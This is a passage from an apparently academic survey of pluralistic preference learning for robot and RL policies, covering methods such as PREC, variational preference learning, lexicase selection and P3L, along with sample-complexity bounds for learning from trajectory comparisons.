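In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) adapt EM for developers who can maintain only a few policies. In the United States, for example, powered leg exoskeletons for medical use require software validation and clinical evaluation, so a separate learned policy for every patient would be hard to validate. Their method, PREC (preference-based reward clustering), sorts users into groups and trains one policy per group. The developer chooses the number of groups.

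PREC first trains a shared encoder, a neural network that turns each state and action into 128 features. The encoder learns by predicting how the state will change in the next step, using everyone's trajectories and no labels, so mistaken labels cannot affect it. The developer then freezes the encoder and trains a small reward network for each group, with the features as input.

The E-step assigns each user entirely to their most probable group. In the M-step, a user's labels count fully towards that group's reward and with a weight of 0.05 towards every other group's. Kim and colleagues call this a leaky update, and it addresses the problem that Cleo illustrates. If she is alone in type 2, Ada's and Ben's labels, weighted at 0.05, keep the fitted door gap at −2.5. Kim and colleagues proved that each round raises a single objective or leaves it unchanged. As with ordinary EM, this doesn't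 guarantee the best grouping.

Each user labels a single 50-step segment good or bad instead of comparing two segments, and the model's log-odds of "good" equal the segment's average reward per step. Adding a constant to the reward at every step would change the probability of "good", so these labels carry some information that comparisons of equal-length clips lack. But they depend on how strict each user is. All the simulated users had the same threshold, so the experiments don't show whether PREC would separate a strict user from a lenient one with the same tastes.

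Kim and colleagues tested PREC on four simulated walking and running tasks, with 30 scripted users per task. Each user scored a segment by a weighted sum of three qualities, such as stable posture and energy efficiency, and labeled it good if the score exceeded 0.5. Each method grouped the users based on 50 labels per user, and the team measured how similar the true weights were within each group using the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1. For two groups, PREC scored 0.64 and the best alternative 0.62. For five groups, the scores were 0.54 and 0.27, although the alternative was given the three true qualities and PREC was not. The alternatives estimate each user's tastes separately before grouping them, which works poorly with only 50 labels per user. PREC pools the labels of similar users while forming the groups.

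The team then trained policies and scored them by each user's own weights. Users gave 50 labels each on two tasks and 100 on the other two. With three or five groups, PREC was at or near the top for average satisfaction, for the worst-off 30% of users and for the geometric mean, which penalises inequality. Its lead largely persisted when noise altered 16% or 28% of the labels. The leaky update raised the average score of the worst-off users from 0.36 to 0.48 on one task, but only from 0.565 to 0.574 on another.

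Grouping users stops helping once each user gives enough labels. On a hopping task, PREC did best overall with 10 to 50 labels per user, although a single pooled policy served the worst-off users about as well. With 500 labels per user, learning a separate reward for each user gave the highest average satisfaction.

One of the baselines came from Xue, An and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences*. Their 100 scripted annotators all share one reward function and are diverse only in how random, short-sighted or error-prone their answers are, so the method learns a single reward. It stabilises the fit by strongly pulling the reward network's internal representation towards a fixed distribution, and gives more weight to networks whose representation departs further from it. In the PREC experiments it tended to do better than simple pooling, but it still used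 one policy for all 30 users.

### A latent vector for each annotator

People may not fall into a few distinct groups. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduces variational preference learning, which replaces the type with a latent vector z, a short list of numbers that can place a person between types.

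The method trains two networks together. An encoder reads a set of labelled comparisons from one person and outputs a normal distribution over z. A reward network takes a state s and a value of z and outputs the reward r(s, z). Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid \text{answers})}\big[\log P(y \mid s_A, s_B, z)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid \text{answers}) \,\|\, p(z)\big),$$

where q is the encoder's distribution and P is the Bradley-Terry probability of answer y when a person with vector z compares states s_A and s_B. The last term penalises the encoder for moving away from a distribution p(z) that is the same for everyone. The method doesn't need annotators' names or any other information about them, only a record of which answers came from the same person.

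The developer trains one policy that takes z as an extra input. A new user answers a few questions (2 to 16 in the robot experiments), and the encoder turns the answers into a z for the policy.

Training one policy for all values of z is difficult because comparisons don't determine the scale of each person's rewards. Poddar and colleagues found that the learned scales differed greatly between users. They therefore replaced each state's reward with the average probability that the user prefers that state to other states from the data, a Borda count for one person. This put everyone's rewards between 0 and 1 and raised success rates in a maze task.

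However, replacing the rewards can also change which policy is best. Suppose three equally common states are worth 0, 1 and 10 to a user. With a noise parameter of 1, their new rewards are 0.26, 0.41 and 0.83. Under the original rewards, visiting the best state once and the worst state three times is worth 10, while visiting the middle state four times is worth 4. Under the new rewards, the totals are 1.60 and 1.64, so the policy would choose the middle state.

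The team tested variational preference learning with simulated users on four robot tasks. In the maze, each user wanted an agent to reach one of two places, or one of ten in a harder version. In another task, a robot arm had to put a box in one of two places. The training data contained 5,000 sets of answers for the maze and 10,000 for the arm. The baselines were a pooled Bradley-Terry reward and distributional preference learning. In the two-goal maze, policies trained on the baselines' rewards converged on a wrong goal, while variational preference learning performed nearly as well as a policy that was given each user's goal. With the robot arm, the baselines chose a location at random.

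*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* states that variational preference learning considers only one-step settings. This is true of two of the tasks it was tested on, in which a household robot chooses where to put an object, but in the maze and robot arm tasks the policies act over many steps. The labels, though, compare single states rather than segments. In the maze, users preferred whichever state was closer to their goal along the shortest path. That distance accounts for all the later steps, so the learner never had to work out how much each step of a segment contributed to a user's preference. The experiments therefore show that the method can produce personalised policies for multi-step tasks, but not that it can learn rewards from trajectory comparisons.

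### Reports of posterior collapse

Variational methods can suffer from posterior collapse, in which the encoder outputs the same distribution whatever the person answered. This minimizes the penalty term, but z then carries no information about the person, so the reward network can only learn a pooled reward.

*Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that this collapse happens to variational preference learning on language data. Its diagnostic reverses every answer a user gave, creating a fictitious user with opposite tastes. If training has succeeded, the mean of z becomes its mirror image and the variance stays the same. After a collapse, the reversal makes almost no difference. The paper uses this mirror property to design a new way to train the encoder.

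The original experiments may have avoided collapse partly because of how they weighted the penalty. Poddar and colleagues set the weight to 0.0001 in one language experiment and 0 in the others, which leaves little or no pressure to collapse. In the robot tasks, they varied the weight between 0 and 1 during training.

The evidence of collapse in robot tasks is weaker. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* also reports posterior collapse in a simulated humanoid and a simulated kitchen, but its appendix describes a numerical failure in which the encoder began to output "not a number" values. Giving the encoder fewer answers at a time often helped, so the final humanoid runs used single comparisons. One comparison gives the encoder almost nothing from which to infer a person's tastes, so the method's poor results on the humanoid task are little evidence of how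 well it works with several linked answers.

The amount of data may matter more than collapse. When Kim and colleagues adapted variational preference learning to good-or-bad labels, it performed worse than PREC. They attributed this to having too few labels per person to determine each z. They had 30 users, whereas the original experiments had thousands of sets of answers.

### Selecting candidates with anonymous labels

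Boldi and colleagues' Pareto-optimal preference learning searches for policies that each satisfy a different set of mutually compatible anonymous labels. The same procedure can also produce reward functions. A policy satisfies a label if it gives the actions in the preferred segment a higher total log-probability than those in the rejected one. Contrastive preference learning scores segments the same way.

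The search uses lexicase selection, a technique from evolutionary computation:

1. Create a population of random candidate policies.
2. Shuffle the labels.
3. Keep only the candidates that pass the first label. If none do, skip that label and keep them all.
4. Repeat with the next label until one candidate is left or the labels run out. If several are left, pick one at random.
5. Copy the winner into a new population, and return to step 2 with a new shuffle until that population is full.
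6. Add small random changes to the new population and start again from step 2.

Suppose the labels for the two-door robot cover the choice of door and whether to move or wait, and there are four candidates:

| Candidate | Passes "top beats bottom" | Passes "bottom beats top" | Passes "moving beats waiting" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | No |
| 4 | No | Yes | No |

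All annotators prefer moving to waiting, so candidates 3 and 4 are always eliminated. The first door label in the shuffle then determines whether candidate 1 or candidate 2 is selected. If 60% of the door labels favour the top door, candidate 1 is selected 60% of the time and candidate 2 40% of the time. This preserves the minority's policy, which a pooled fit would have lost.

The selection step also protects mistaken labels, because it cannot distinguish them from minority preferences. If 10% of the labels comparing moving with waiting are wrong, a wrong one comes first in 10% of the shuffles, and candidate 3 or 4 wins.

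Boldi and colleagues' theorem states that, if the labels contain no errors, each group's optimal policy is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy passes all the same labels and at least one more. The proof assumes that a group's optimal policy passes all of that group's labels. But a policy that never makes mistakes gives probability zero to every clip containing a mistake, so it cannot rank two such clips.

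The theorem also requires every group to have labelled the disputed pairs. Suppose one group likes the top door and vacuuming but has compared only the doors, while another group has labelled idling as better than vacuuming. A policy that uses the top door and idles agrees with all of these labels, so it beats the policy that the first group wants. Even when the theorem's conditions are met, it doesn't guarantee that a search through a finite population will find the right policies.

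Both robot experiments used simulated annotators whose answers followed the regret model. In the two-door experiment, the search drew 640 labels every ten rounds, and each selection used 64 of them. The baseline, which served only one of the two groups, trained 500 copies of a policy by contrastive preference learning. For each group, the team picked the ten policies that suited that group best.

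The other experiment used the MetaWorld robot-arm tasks. One group wanted the arm to finish quickly, and the other wanted its joints to move slowly. Annotators compared 150-step clips, and the team repeated each run with ten random seeds. The method tended to find better policies for each group than the baseline did, and a better compromise between the groups.

Boldi and colleagues show these results as plots and maps of where the robot went, without success rates. The baseline is also a weak test of the method because all 500 copies optimise the same pooled objective, so little pushes them to specialise. A comparison with a method that uses linked labels would have shown how much the missing links reduced performance.

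### Finding preference directions

P3L (preference-PCA pluralistic learning), the method proposed in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, assumes that people's tastes differ along a small number of directions. An encoder turns each trajectory τ into a vector φ(τ). In the anonymous version, it learns without labels, by giving similar vectors to two partly masked copies of the same trajectory and different vectors to different trajectories. For each label, the method calculates the difference

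$$d = \phi(\tau_{\text{preferred}}) - \phi(\tau_{\text{rejected}}).$$

Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the directions along which these differences vary most. P3L keeps each direction w and its opposite, since one user may want more of what another wants less of.

A new user compares some pairs of trajectories, and each direction receives the weight

$$k_j = \frac{\exp\big(\text{mean of } \log \sigma(w_j \cdot d)\big)}{\sum_l \exp\big(\text{mean of } \log \sigma(w_l \cdot d)\big)},$$

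where σ is the Bradley-Terry curve and the mean runs over the user's answers. The user's reward for a trajectory is the weighted sum of its components along the directions, and a standard algorithm trains a policy on it.

Suppose the directions are "top door", "bottom door", "more vacuuming" and "less vacuuming", and a user always picks the top door in pairs that differ by one unit along the door direction and not at all in vacuuming. The four directions give each answer probabilities of 0.73, 0.27, 0.5 and 0.5, so their weights are 0.37, 0.13, 0.25 and 0.25. The vacuuming directions cancel, which leaves a reward of 0.23 for using the top door. The formula averages over answers, so sixty such answers would give the same weights as three, though the weights would be more reliable.

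Anonymous labels have little effect on the PCA directions. Reversing a label changes the difference d to −d, but PCA uses products of the components of d, which stay the same when every sign changes. Standard PCA first subtracts the average difference, so the labels can still affect the directions through that average. If opposite preferences balance, however, the average is close to zero. The directions then describe how the recorded trajectories differ, regardless of which ones annotators preferred, and the system learns almost everything about preferences from the new user.

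The linked version uses the labels to train the encoder to place two trajectories close together if the same annotator preferred both, and further apart if different annotators preferred them.

The experiments covered driving, reaching for targets, and controlling a humanoid and a kitchen robot. Each simulated user cared about one objective, such as opening the microwave or moving the kettle. The table gives the percentage of a new user's held-out comparisons that each method predicted correctly.

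| Task (number of user types) | Training pairs | New user's answers | Single reward | Variational | P3L, anonymous | P3L, linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving (3) | 300 | 30 | 70.2 | 66.7 | 78.7 | 84.9 |
| Reaching (4) | 600 | 60 | 54.7 | 52.0 | 93.5 | 93.0 |
| Humanoid (5) | 1,000 | 250 | 76.3 | 74.9 | 77.9 | 88.3 |
| Kitchen (2) | 100 | 15 | 50.0 | 50.4 | 90.4 | 100.0 |
| Kitchen (3) | 900 | 90 | 53.2 | 51.4 | 82.7 | 84.1 |
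| Kitchen (4) | 2,400 | 180 | 55.3 | 51.7 | 72.2 | 78.4 |

In the reaching task, P3L could also adapt to a user whose goal was missing from the training labels. With 30 answers from that user, the anonymous version predicted 94% of comparisons correctly, compared with 42% for variational preference learning. This is consistent with the directions coming from the trajectories rather than from the training users' tastes. P3L also trains much faster. On the humanoid task, the anonymous version took 14 seconds, while variational preference learning took about five hours.

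The policies are less impressive. In the kitchen, the robot completed the task each user wanted in the following percentages of attempts:

| User types | Single reward | Variational | P3L, anonymous | P3L, linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 36 | 33 | 83 |
| 3 | 18 | 13 | 24 | 80 |
| 4 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 66 |

With three types, the anonymous version predicted 83% of comparisons correctly, but its policies opened the microwave in only 70% of attempts, moved the kettle in 3% and never flipped the light switch. The linked version did far better, but it also used a different encoder, so the links may not explain the whole gap. On the reaching task the gap was small, with average returns of 28.6 for the anonymous version and 31.7 for the linked one, compared with 16.7 for a single pooled reward.

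### How anonymous methods get around the limits

The theorems about anonymous comparisons concern what a learner can find out about the population, such as the number of types and which preferences occur together. Neither anonymous method requires this information. Suppose half the population likes the top door and vacuuming, and the other half likes the bottom door and idling. When anonymous labels are shuffled, the first label about doors is unrelated to the first about vacuuming, so lexicase selection keeps all four combinations, including two that nobody wants. The extra candidates do little harm if each new user's answers can rule them out, although ten independent disagreements would produce 1,024 combinations.

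These methods don't need linked training data, which can be useful when a company has already removed the annotators' identities. Choosing among the candidates does require linked labels, since the answers must come from the same user. In one experiment with a single-step task, Boldi and colleagues selected each group's reward using same-group labels that amounted to 2% of the training set. In P3L, new users gave between 15 and 250 answers.

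Lexicase selection also depends on consistent labels. If all annotators were indifferent and chose at random, their labels would contradict one another, and the method would produce policies for groups that don't exist. P3L depends instead on having few directions to weigh. Its developers set the number of directions in advance, after trying several values. If a person's tastes depend on something outside those directions, their reward cannot reflect it.

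### How much evidence comes from people

In all the robot, driving and navigation experiments described here, a program produced the labels from a known reward or score, without human annotators. Kim and colleagues leave tests with real people and physical robots to future work. Poddar and colleagues note that realistic preference data from diverse users does not yet exist at scale, and they created artificial users for their language experiments. For example, one user ranked answers by an existing dataset's helpfulness scores and another by its honesty scores. With a seven-billion-parameter language model, variational preference learning predicted 76% of these users' choices, compared with 47% for a pooled reward.

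One experiment used human judgements. Boldi and colleagues applied lexicase selection to the public chatbot dataset that mixes helpfulness and harmlessness labels. The average of the selected reward functions scored the harmful answer higher in 17.6% of jailbreak pairs, compared with 25.1% for the standard model, but was slightly less accurate on helpfulness. Rating each answer by the 10th percentile of its rewards lowered the jailbreak figure to 15.0%, slightly worse than the cautious version of categorical distributional preference learning. The task has only one step, and the hidden context was the objective behind each label rather than an annotator's lasting tastes.

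The simulated users are also easier to tell apart than real people would be. P3L's users each care about a single objective. PREC's users have more varied tastes, but they all judge the same three qualities by the same threshold. None of the tests that recover several rewards include users who have the same tastes but consistently judge clips by different standards, such as partial return and regret. The tests therefore don't show whether a method would mistake a difference in standards for a difference in taste.

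## How many comparisons are needed

The experiments on recovering several rewards used anywhere from 50 labels per user to 10,000 sets of answers, but each shows only what was enough for one task. Theorists have proved many bounds that hold for whole classes of tasks when the trajectory comparisons all come from one reward function. They have proved far fewer for hidden user types, and some of the most detailed of these don't involve comparisons.

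### What a bound measures

Learning from comparisons requires the agent to run episodes and people to answer questions. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, count the episodes and questions separately. This matters because simulated episodes are often easy to generate, while every answer takes a person's time.

Some bounds limit the cumulative regret over T rounds of training. When this regret grows with √T, as in the bounds for partially observed reward-states, halving the average loss takes four times as many comparisons. Other bounds limit the simple regret, which is the loss of the final policy alone. With a fixed dataset of labels, the bound limits how far the learned policy falls short of the best one.

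The size of a bound depends mainly on the number of unknowns in the reward, the length of the episode, how well the data cover the behaviour of good policies, and the slope of the preference curve. The two-door robot has four states and three actions, so a reward with a separate number for each state-action pair has 12 unknowns. The slope can outweigh all the other factors.

### The flat end of the preference curve

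The Bradley-Terry curve is steepest where two trajectories have equal returns. Its slope is P(1 − P), where P is the probability of preferring the better trajectory, so it falls from 0.25 at equal returns towards zero as the gap grows.

Suppose an annotator with β = 1 compares a trajectory in which the two-door robot goes straight through a door, for a return of 0, with one in which it waits for all ten steps, for a return of −10. The annotator prefers the first with probability 0.99995, and the slope of this probability with respect to the difference in return is 0.000045. If the return for waiting were −11 instead of −10, the probability would rise by only 0.00003. The learner can therefore infer that waiting is worse, but very little about how much worse.

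By a standard calculation, n comparisons of the same pair give an estimate of the gap with a standard error of about 1/√(n × slope). The last column shows how many comparisons are needed to reduce this error to 0.5.

| Gap in return | Probability of preferring the better one | Slope | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 16 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.105 | 38 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0066 | 600 |
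| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | 88,000 |

Most of the bounds use the smallest slope that any pair could have. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, the total rewards of two trajectories of H steps can differ by up to H, and the smallest slope is about e^(−H). Its inverse is about 22,000 for ten steps and 485 million for twenty.

Real learners can usually avoid the worst of this exponential growth by comparing short segments, or trajectories of similar quality. The growth also depends on β staying the same for trajectories of any length. If annotators judged the average reward per step instead of the total, β would in effect be 1/H and the slope would never fall below about 0.2. The same accuracy would then take 1,600 comparisons at a gap of 0 and about 2,000 at a gap of 10. Close pairs would need more comparisons than under a constant β and distant pairs far fewer, and the number needed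 would grow with the square of the episode's length. None of the human data described so far shows how β changes with length.

### Regret when the agent chooses the trajectories

*Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021) gave some of the first regret bounds for this setting that hold after a finite number of rounds. In each round the learner runs two policies and receives one answer, and the regret averages the two policies' losses.

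A trajectory's score is a weighted sum of d features. The learner knows the features but not the weights. The features can describe the whole trajectory, such as whether the robot ever turned back, so the best policy may depend on the history. If the learner knows the transition probabilities, the regret is at most

$$\tilde{O}\left(S H d \sqrt{T}\right),$$

where S is the number of states and Õ hides constants and logarithms. If it also has to learn the transitions, which depend on the number of actions A as well, the bound becomes

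$$\tilde{O}\left((\sqrt{d} + H^2 + S)\sqrt{dT} + \sqrt{SATH}\right).$$

Both bounds grow with √T, so having to learn how the environment works does not change the rate. The proof handles the very large number of history-dependent policies by showing that those optimal for some set of weights form a much simpler collection.

The annotator has to follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and the learner must be given limits on the size of the features and weights. These headline formulas also leave out the slope, although the algorithm's margin of error for the weights is proportional to the largest inverse slope. The algorithm may also be impossible to run on anything but tiny tasks. *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao, 2026) points out that it has to optimise over a huge class of policies, with no clear way of doing so.

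### Turning comparisons back into rewards

Wang and colleagues take a different route. Reinforcement learning from numerical rewards already has many algorithms with guarantees, so they place an interface between the annotator and one of these algorithms. The interface works as follows:

1. Run a random policy once and keep its trajectory, τ₀, as a reference.
2. Keep a set of all the reward functions that fit the answers so far.
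3. When the algorithm asks for the reward of a trajectory τ, check whether the functions in the set nearly agree on how much better τ is than τ₀.
4. If they do, return that difference without asking anyone.
5. If they don't, ask for many comparisons of τ with τ₀, convert the share of wins into a difference in return, and remove the functions that no longer fit.

The algorithm needs exactly as many episodes as it would with real rewards. The number of comparisons is at most

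$$\tilde{O}\left(\frac{d_R^{\,2}}{\alpha^2\, g(\epsilon)^2}\right),$$

where α is the smallest slope for gaps between −H and H, d_R is the eluder dimension of the set of possible rewards, and g(ε) is the error in the rewards that the algorithm can tolerate while still finding a policy within ε of the best. The number of episodes does not appear. Asking people about every episode would have made their workload grow with the length of training, whereas here they only have to answer enough questions to settle the reward.

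The slope α appears squared, and for gaps of up to 10 the factor 1/α² is about 485 million. The table above suggests that the number of comparisons needed grows only in proportion to 1/α, because nearly certain answers also vary less. But the interface compares every trajectory with one from a random policy, so as the agent improves, the gaps get larger and the comparisons tend to fall on flat parts of the curve.

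The guarantee is also more limited when people compare whole trajectories. Standard algorithms need a reward after every step, which the interface can supply only if people compare single steps. With whole-trajectory comparisons, the interface works only for algorithms that learn from one number per episode.

Wang and colleagues also proved that the learner has to know the preference curve. Otherwise, it may be unable to determine the best policy even when only two curves are possible. Suppose a gamble wins 40% of the time, and an annotator prefers winning to a safe option with probability 0.88, the safe option to losing with probability 0.73, and winning to losing with probability 0.95. If the safe option is worth 0, then under the Bradley-Terry curve winning is worth 2 and losing −1. The gamble is worth 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2 on average, so the agent should take it. Under another curve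 that rises more steeply between gaps of 1 and 1.2, the same answers could mean that winning is worth only 1.2. The gamble would then be worth −0.12, and the agent should choose the safe option. More comparisons would not help, because the annotator's answers have the same probabilities in both cases.

They proved the same for an annotator who never makes mistakes, whose preference curve is flat everywhere except at a gap of zero. The gambles Knox and colleagues constructed are examples of this.

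### Learning from recorded comparisons

A learner with a fixed dataset cannot request comparisons of trajectories it is unsure of, so it depends on what the data cover. In ordinary reinforcement learning, it is often enough for each step of a good policy to appear reasonably often in the data. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that this per-step coverage is not enough when people compare trajectories, even if the reward is a sum over steps. Its bound depends on how well the data cover whole trajectories, and its lower bounds prove that no method can avoid this dependence in general.

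Comparisons can fail to identify the best trajectory even when the data cover every action. In a two-step task, the agent chooses A or A′ and then B or B′. The data contain only two trajectories, "A, B′" and "A′, B", so every action appears in half the data. Annotators find the two trajectories equally good. A and B might be worth 1 each and the other two actions 0, which would make "A, B" the best choice. But the annotators would give the same answers if A′ and B′ were the valuable pair instead. If the recorded agent had chosen its second action independently of its first, the data would also have included "A, B" and "A′, B′", and comparing those would have shown which pair was valuable.

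Coverage of trajectories can be exponentially worse than coverage of steps. If the recorded agent chose between two actions at random at each of ten steps, it took any particular action half the time but produced any particular sequence only once in 1,024 episodes on average. Such low coverage of trajectories does not always make learning difficult. When rewards add up over steps, this random data would be quite informative, because different sequences share steps in every combination.

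### Newer bounds for a single reward

Recent work extends these guarantees to larger tasks and to algorithms that a computer could run. *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (Feng and Fu, 2025) covers tasks in which the learner estimates the value of each action with a flexible class of functions instead of a table. The algorithm draws a value function at random from those that remain plausible, acts on it, and compares the resulting trajectory with one from an older policy. The regret, averaged over the plausible tasks, is again proportional to √T. The class must contain the true values and stay closed under one-step lookahead, which is hard to check for a neural network. The bound grows polynomially with the inverse slope.

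Pavlovic and colleagues study tasks with continuous states, where rewards and transition probabilities vary smoothly. Their learner gets one answer per pair of episodes, and its running time is polynomial in the number of rounds. It estimates the transitions from the trajectories and the reward from the labels. To explore, it adds random noise to its value estimates, since it can't know in advance which trajectory will turn out to be informative. Over K rounds the regret is at most

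$$\tilde{O}\left(K^{\,1 - \frac{(b-1)^2}{2b(b+1)}}\right),$$

where b is greater than 1 and increases with smoothness. For very smooth tasks the exponent approaches 1/2, the usual rate. With b = 2 it is 11/12, and halving the average loss then takes about 4,000 times as many comparisons instead of four. The value of b falls as the number of dimensions rises, so a robot with many joints needs very smooth rewards and dynamics to get a useful guarantee.

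Often a developer already has some labels and can collect a few more. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, start from the recorded comparisons and use them to form a probability distribution over rewards and transitions. In each round the learner draws two models from this distribution, runs the best policy for each, asks which trajectory is better and updates the distribution. With S states, A actions and K new comparisons, the simple regret is about

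$$\tilde{O}\left(\sqrt{\frac{S^2 A H^3}{K}}\right).$$

For a task the size of the two-door robot's, S²AH³ is 48,000. If we ignore constants, logarithms and the benefit of the recorded data, the bound falls to a tenth of the largest possible loss only after 48,000 comparisons. Christiano and colleagues trained much more complex simulated robots with 700 comparisons. Bounds like this are useful for showing how the number of comparisons needed grows with the size of the task, but they are poor predictions of how many a project will need.

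Agnihotri and colleagues also model how good the annotator is, with one parameter for how carefully the person answers and another for how well they know the true reward. In simulations on two small control tasks, better annotators and more recorded data both reduced regret. Their theorem gives a bound that shrinks exponentially as the recorded dataset grows and the annotator becomes perfect. This part of the theorem deserves some caution because it is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' result that error-free answers can leave the best policy undetermined.

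### How many answers reveal a person's type

Suppose there are two user types and the learner already knows both reward functions, so it only has to work out which type a new person belongs to. It asks the person to compare pairs of trajectories for which type 1 chooses the first 80% of the time and type 2 chooses it 20% of the time. It then picks the type that matches the majority of the answers.

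For a person of type 1, the method fails if the share of first choices drops from its expected 0.8 to 0.5 or less. Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average of independent answers can stray, limits the probability of this after n answers to

$$e^{-2n(0.8-0.5)^2} = e^{-0.18n}.$$

This is below 1% when n is at least 26. The inequality is somewhat loose, and an exact calculation shows that 13 answers are enough.

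The number of comparisons needed depends heavily on how differently the types answer. If they split 60/40 and 40/60, Hoeffding's bound gives 231 answers instead of 26. If the types disagree on only one pair in ten and the learner doesn't know which ones, it needs about ten times as many questions to collect the same number of useful answers. The calculation assumes linked answers and a type that doesn't change.

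### Learning rewards for many people at once

Learning the reward functions themselves is harder. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives bounds for this when people compare trajectories and the data show which answers came from the same person. The theorem covers Markov decision processes with many steps and rewards that need not be sums over steps, although the paper's introduction is about chatbots.

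One approach assumes that everyone cares about the same k features of a trajectory and that people differ only in the weights they give them. The learner has to extract these features from a description of the trajectory with d numbers, where d is much larger than k. With n comparisons from each of N people, it fits the shared features and all the individual weights together. It then chooses a policy for each person that does well even under the least favourable reward consistent with the data.

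For the Bradley-Terry curve, and leaving out a constant and a regularisation term, each person's policy falls short of the best one by at most

$$C\,\sqrt{\frac{k \log \mathcal{N}}{\alpha^4 N n} + \frac{k + \log(N/\delta)}{\alpha^2 n}}.$$

C measures how well the data cover the best policy's trajectories, α is the smallest slope, δ is the probability that the guarantee fails, and 𝒩 measures how many different sets of reward functions the learner has to consider. The first term comes mostly from learning the shared features, and everyone's labels help reduce it. The second comes from learning one person's weights, so only that person's labels reduce it.

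Sharing features across people can greatly reduce how many numbers must be fitted. Suppose d is 1,000, k is 5, there are 200 people, and the features are linear combinations of the longer description. Learning each person's reward separately means fitting 200 × 1,000 = 200,000 numbers. Shared features require 5 × 1,000 numbers for the features and 200 × 5 for the weights, or 6,000 in total. A person who joins later needs only enough comparisons to fit five weights, and Park and colleagues proved a similar bound for that case.

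But no number of other annotators can replace a person's own answers. Park and colleagues proved that any method's worst-case loss is at least proportional to √(k/n). The proof uses one-step tasks, so it doesn't show how much harder long trajectories make the problem. For linear features, the upper bound is larger than this lower bound by a factor of about √k.

The theorem also requires people's weights to be spread fairly evenly over all k dimensions. A population with only two types can meet this condition only if k is at most 2, because two sets of weights span at most two dimensions. Small minorities are also a problem. If hardly anyone cares about noise, for example, the pooled data contain little information about which features make a trajectory noisy.

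### The price of grouping people

Training a policy for every person may be impractical, so Park and colleagues also analyse a version that sorts people into K clusters and learns one reward for each. Increasing K leaves fewer labels per cluster, which makes the estimates noisier, while decreasing it makes people with different tastes share a reward. Their bound contains a term for each effect.

The guarantee is weaker than the one for individual rewards. The part of the average loss that comes from noise shrinks as n^(−1/4) instead of n^(−1/2), so halving it takes 16 times as many comparisons per person instead of four. Park and colleagues say this is mainly because the proof must hold for every way of dividing people into clusters. They must also assume that the data cover the trajectories of every policy, not only the best one. The theorem limits the loss of the resulting policies but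 does not guarantee that the clusters match real groups.

A more recent bound shows the trade-off more directly, though only for one-step choices. In Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation*, the users belong to groups with identical preferences, and the learner wants to serve one particular user. It estimates each user's preferences separately, with a margin of error that reflects how much that user's labels reveal. It then pools the labels of users who appear similar enough, according to a threshold γ. The loss is at most

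$$\tilde{O}\left(\frac{\sqrt{d}\,\big(1 + \gamma\sqrt{N_1}\big)}{\sqrt{\lambda}}\right),$$

where N₁ is the number of pooled labels that come from users with different preferences, and λ measures how much the pooled data reveal about the aspect of preferences they cover least. Suppose that pooling raises λ from 100 to 1,600. Without any mistakes, this cuts the bound to a quarter. But if γ is 0.1 and 900 of the labels come from the wrong users, the factor in brackets is 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 4, and the whole benefit disappears.

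Asking the right extra questions can help more than pooling. When the recorded data cover some aspects of a user's preferences poorly, Liu and colleagues show that one well-chosen new comparison can be worth up to d recorded ones, where d is the dimension of the preference weights. This could greatly reduce the number of comparisons needed for a detailed reward. Their result does not carry over directly to trajectories, because a learner can present any two recorded answers but can't always produce the trajectories that the best question requires.

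### Anonymous answers and a compromise policy

The bounds for several people rely on linked comparisons. Another result from Wang and colleagues also applies to anonymous comparisons if the goal is a single policy for everyone. It allows any probability of preferring one trajectory to another and doesn't require these probabilities to come from a reward. It therefore covers answers from randomly chosen annotators of different types, because a fixed share of people prefer the first trajectory in each pair.

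Without a reward, there is no return to maximize, so the goal is to find a von Neumann winner, a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy. Nash learning from human feedback is also meant to find a policy with this property. Finding one means solving a two-player game in which each player submits a trajectory and the annotator picks the winner. If people care only about the final state, each player can run an existing algorithm that handles changing rewards, which is practical when the number of states is manageable. If they care about the whole trajectory, the amount of data needed can still be bounded, but the method requires more than running two existing algorithms.

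This guarantee covers only how quickly the learner finds a von Neumann winner and does not address which people have which preferences. If 60% of people prefer the top door and 40% prefer the bottom door, always using the top door is a von Neumann winner.

### A new hidden type in every episode

The most detailed bounds for an agent that adapts to its user during an episode are for the reward-mixing Markov decision processes mentioned earlier. Each episode uses one of M reward functions, chosen at random. The agent sees the numerical reward after every step but is never told which function was chosen, and the transition probabilities are the same for all M.

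In their 2022 paper, Kwon and colleagues learn such a task by matching moments. For a list of state-action pairs x₁, …, x_q and rewards z₁, …, z_q, the moment is

$$\mathbf{M}(x, z) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m \prod_{i=1}^{q} \mu_m(x_i, z_i),$$

where w_m is the share of type m and μ_m(x_i, z_i) is the probability that this type gives reward z_i at x_i. It is the probability of seeing all these rewards together in one episode. The algorithm first explores, collecting more data about combinations that the agent can easily reach together. It then searches for any mixture of M types whose moments agree with the data, and returns the best history-dependent policy for that mixture.

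Kwon and colleagues proved that combinations of up to 2M − 1 steps are enough. Since an episode has only H steps, the longest combination needed is d = min(2M − 1, H), and the number of episodes is about

$$\frac{(SA)^d}{\epsilon^2} \cdot \mathrm{poly}(d, H, Z)^d,$$

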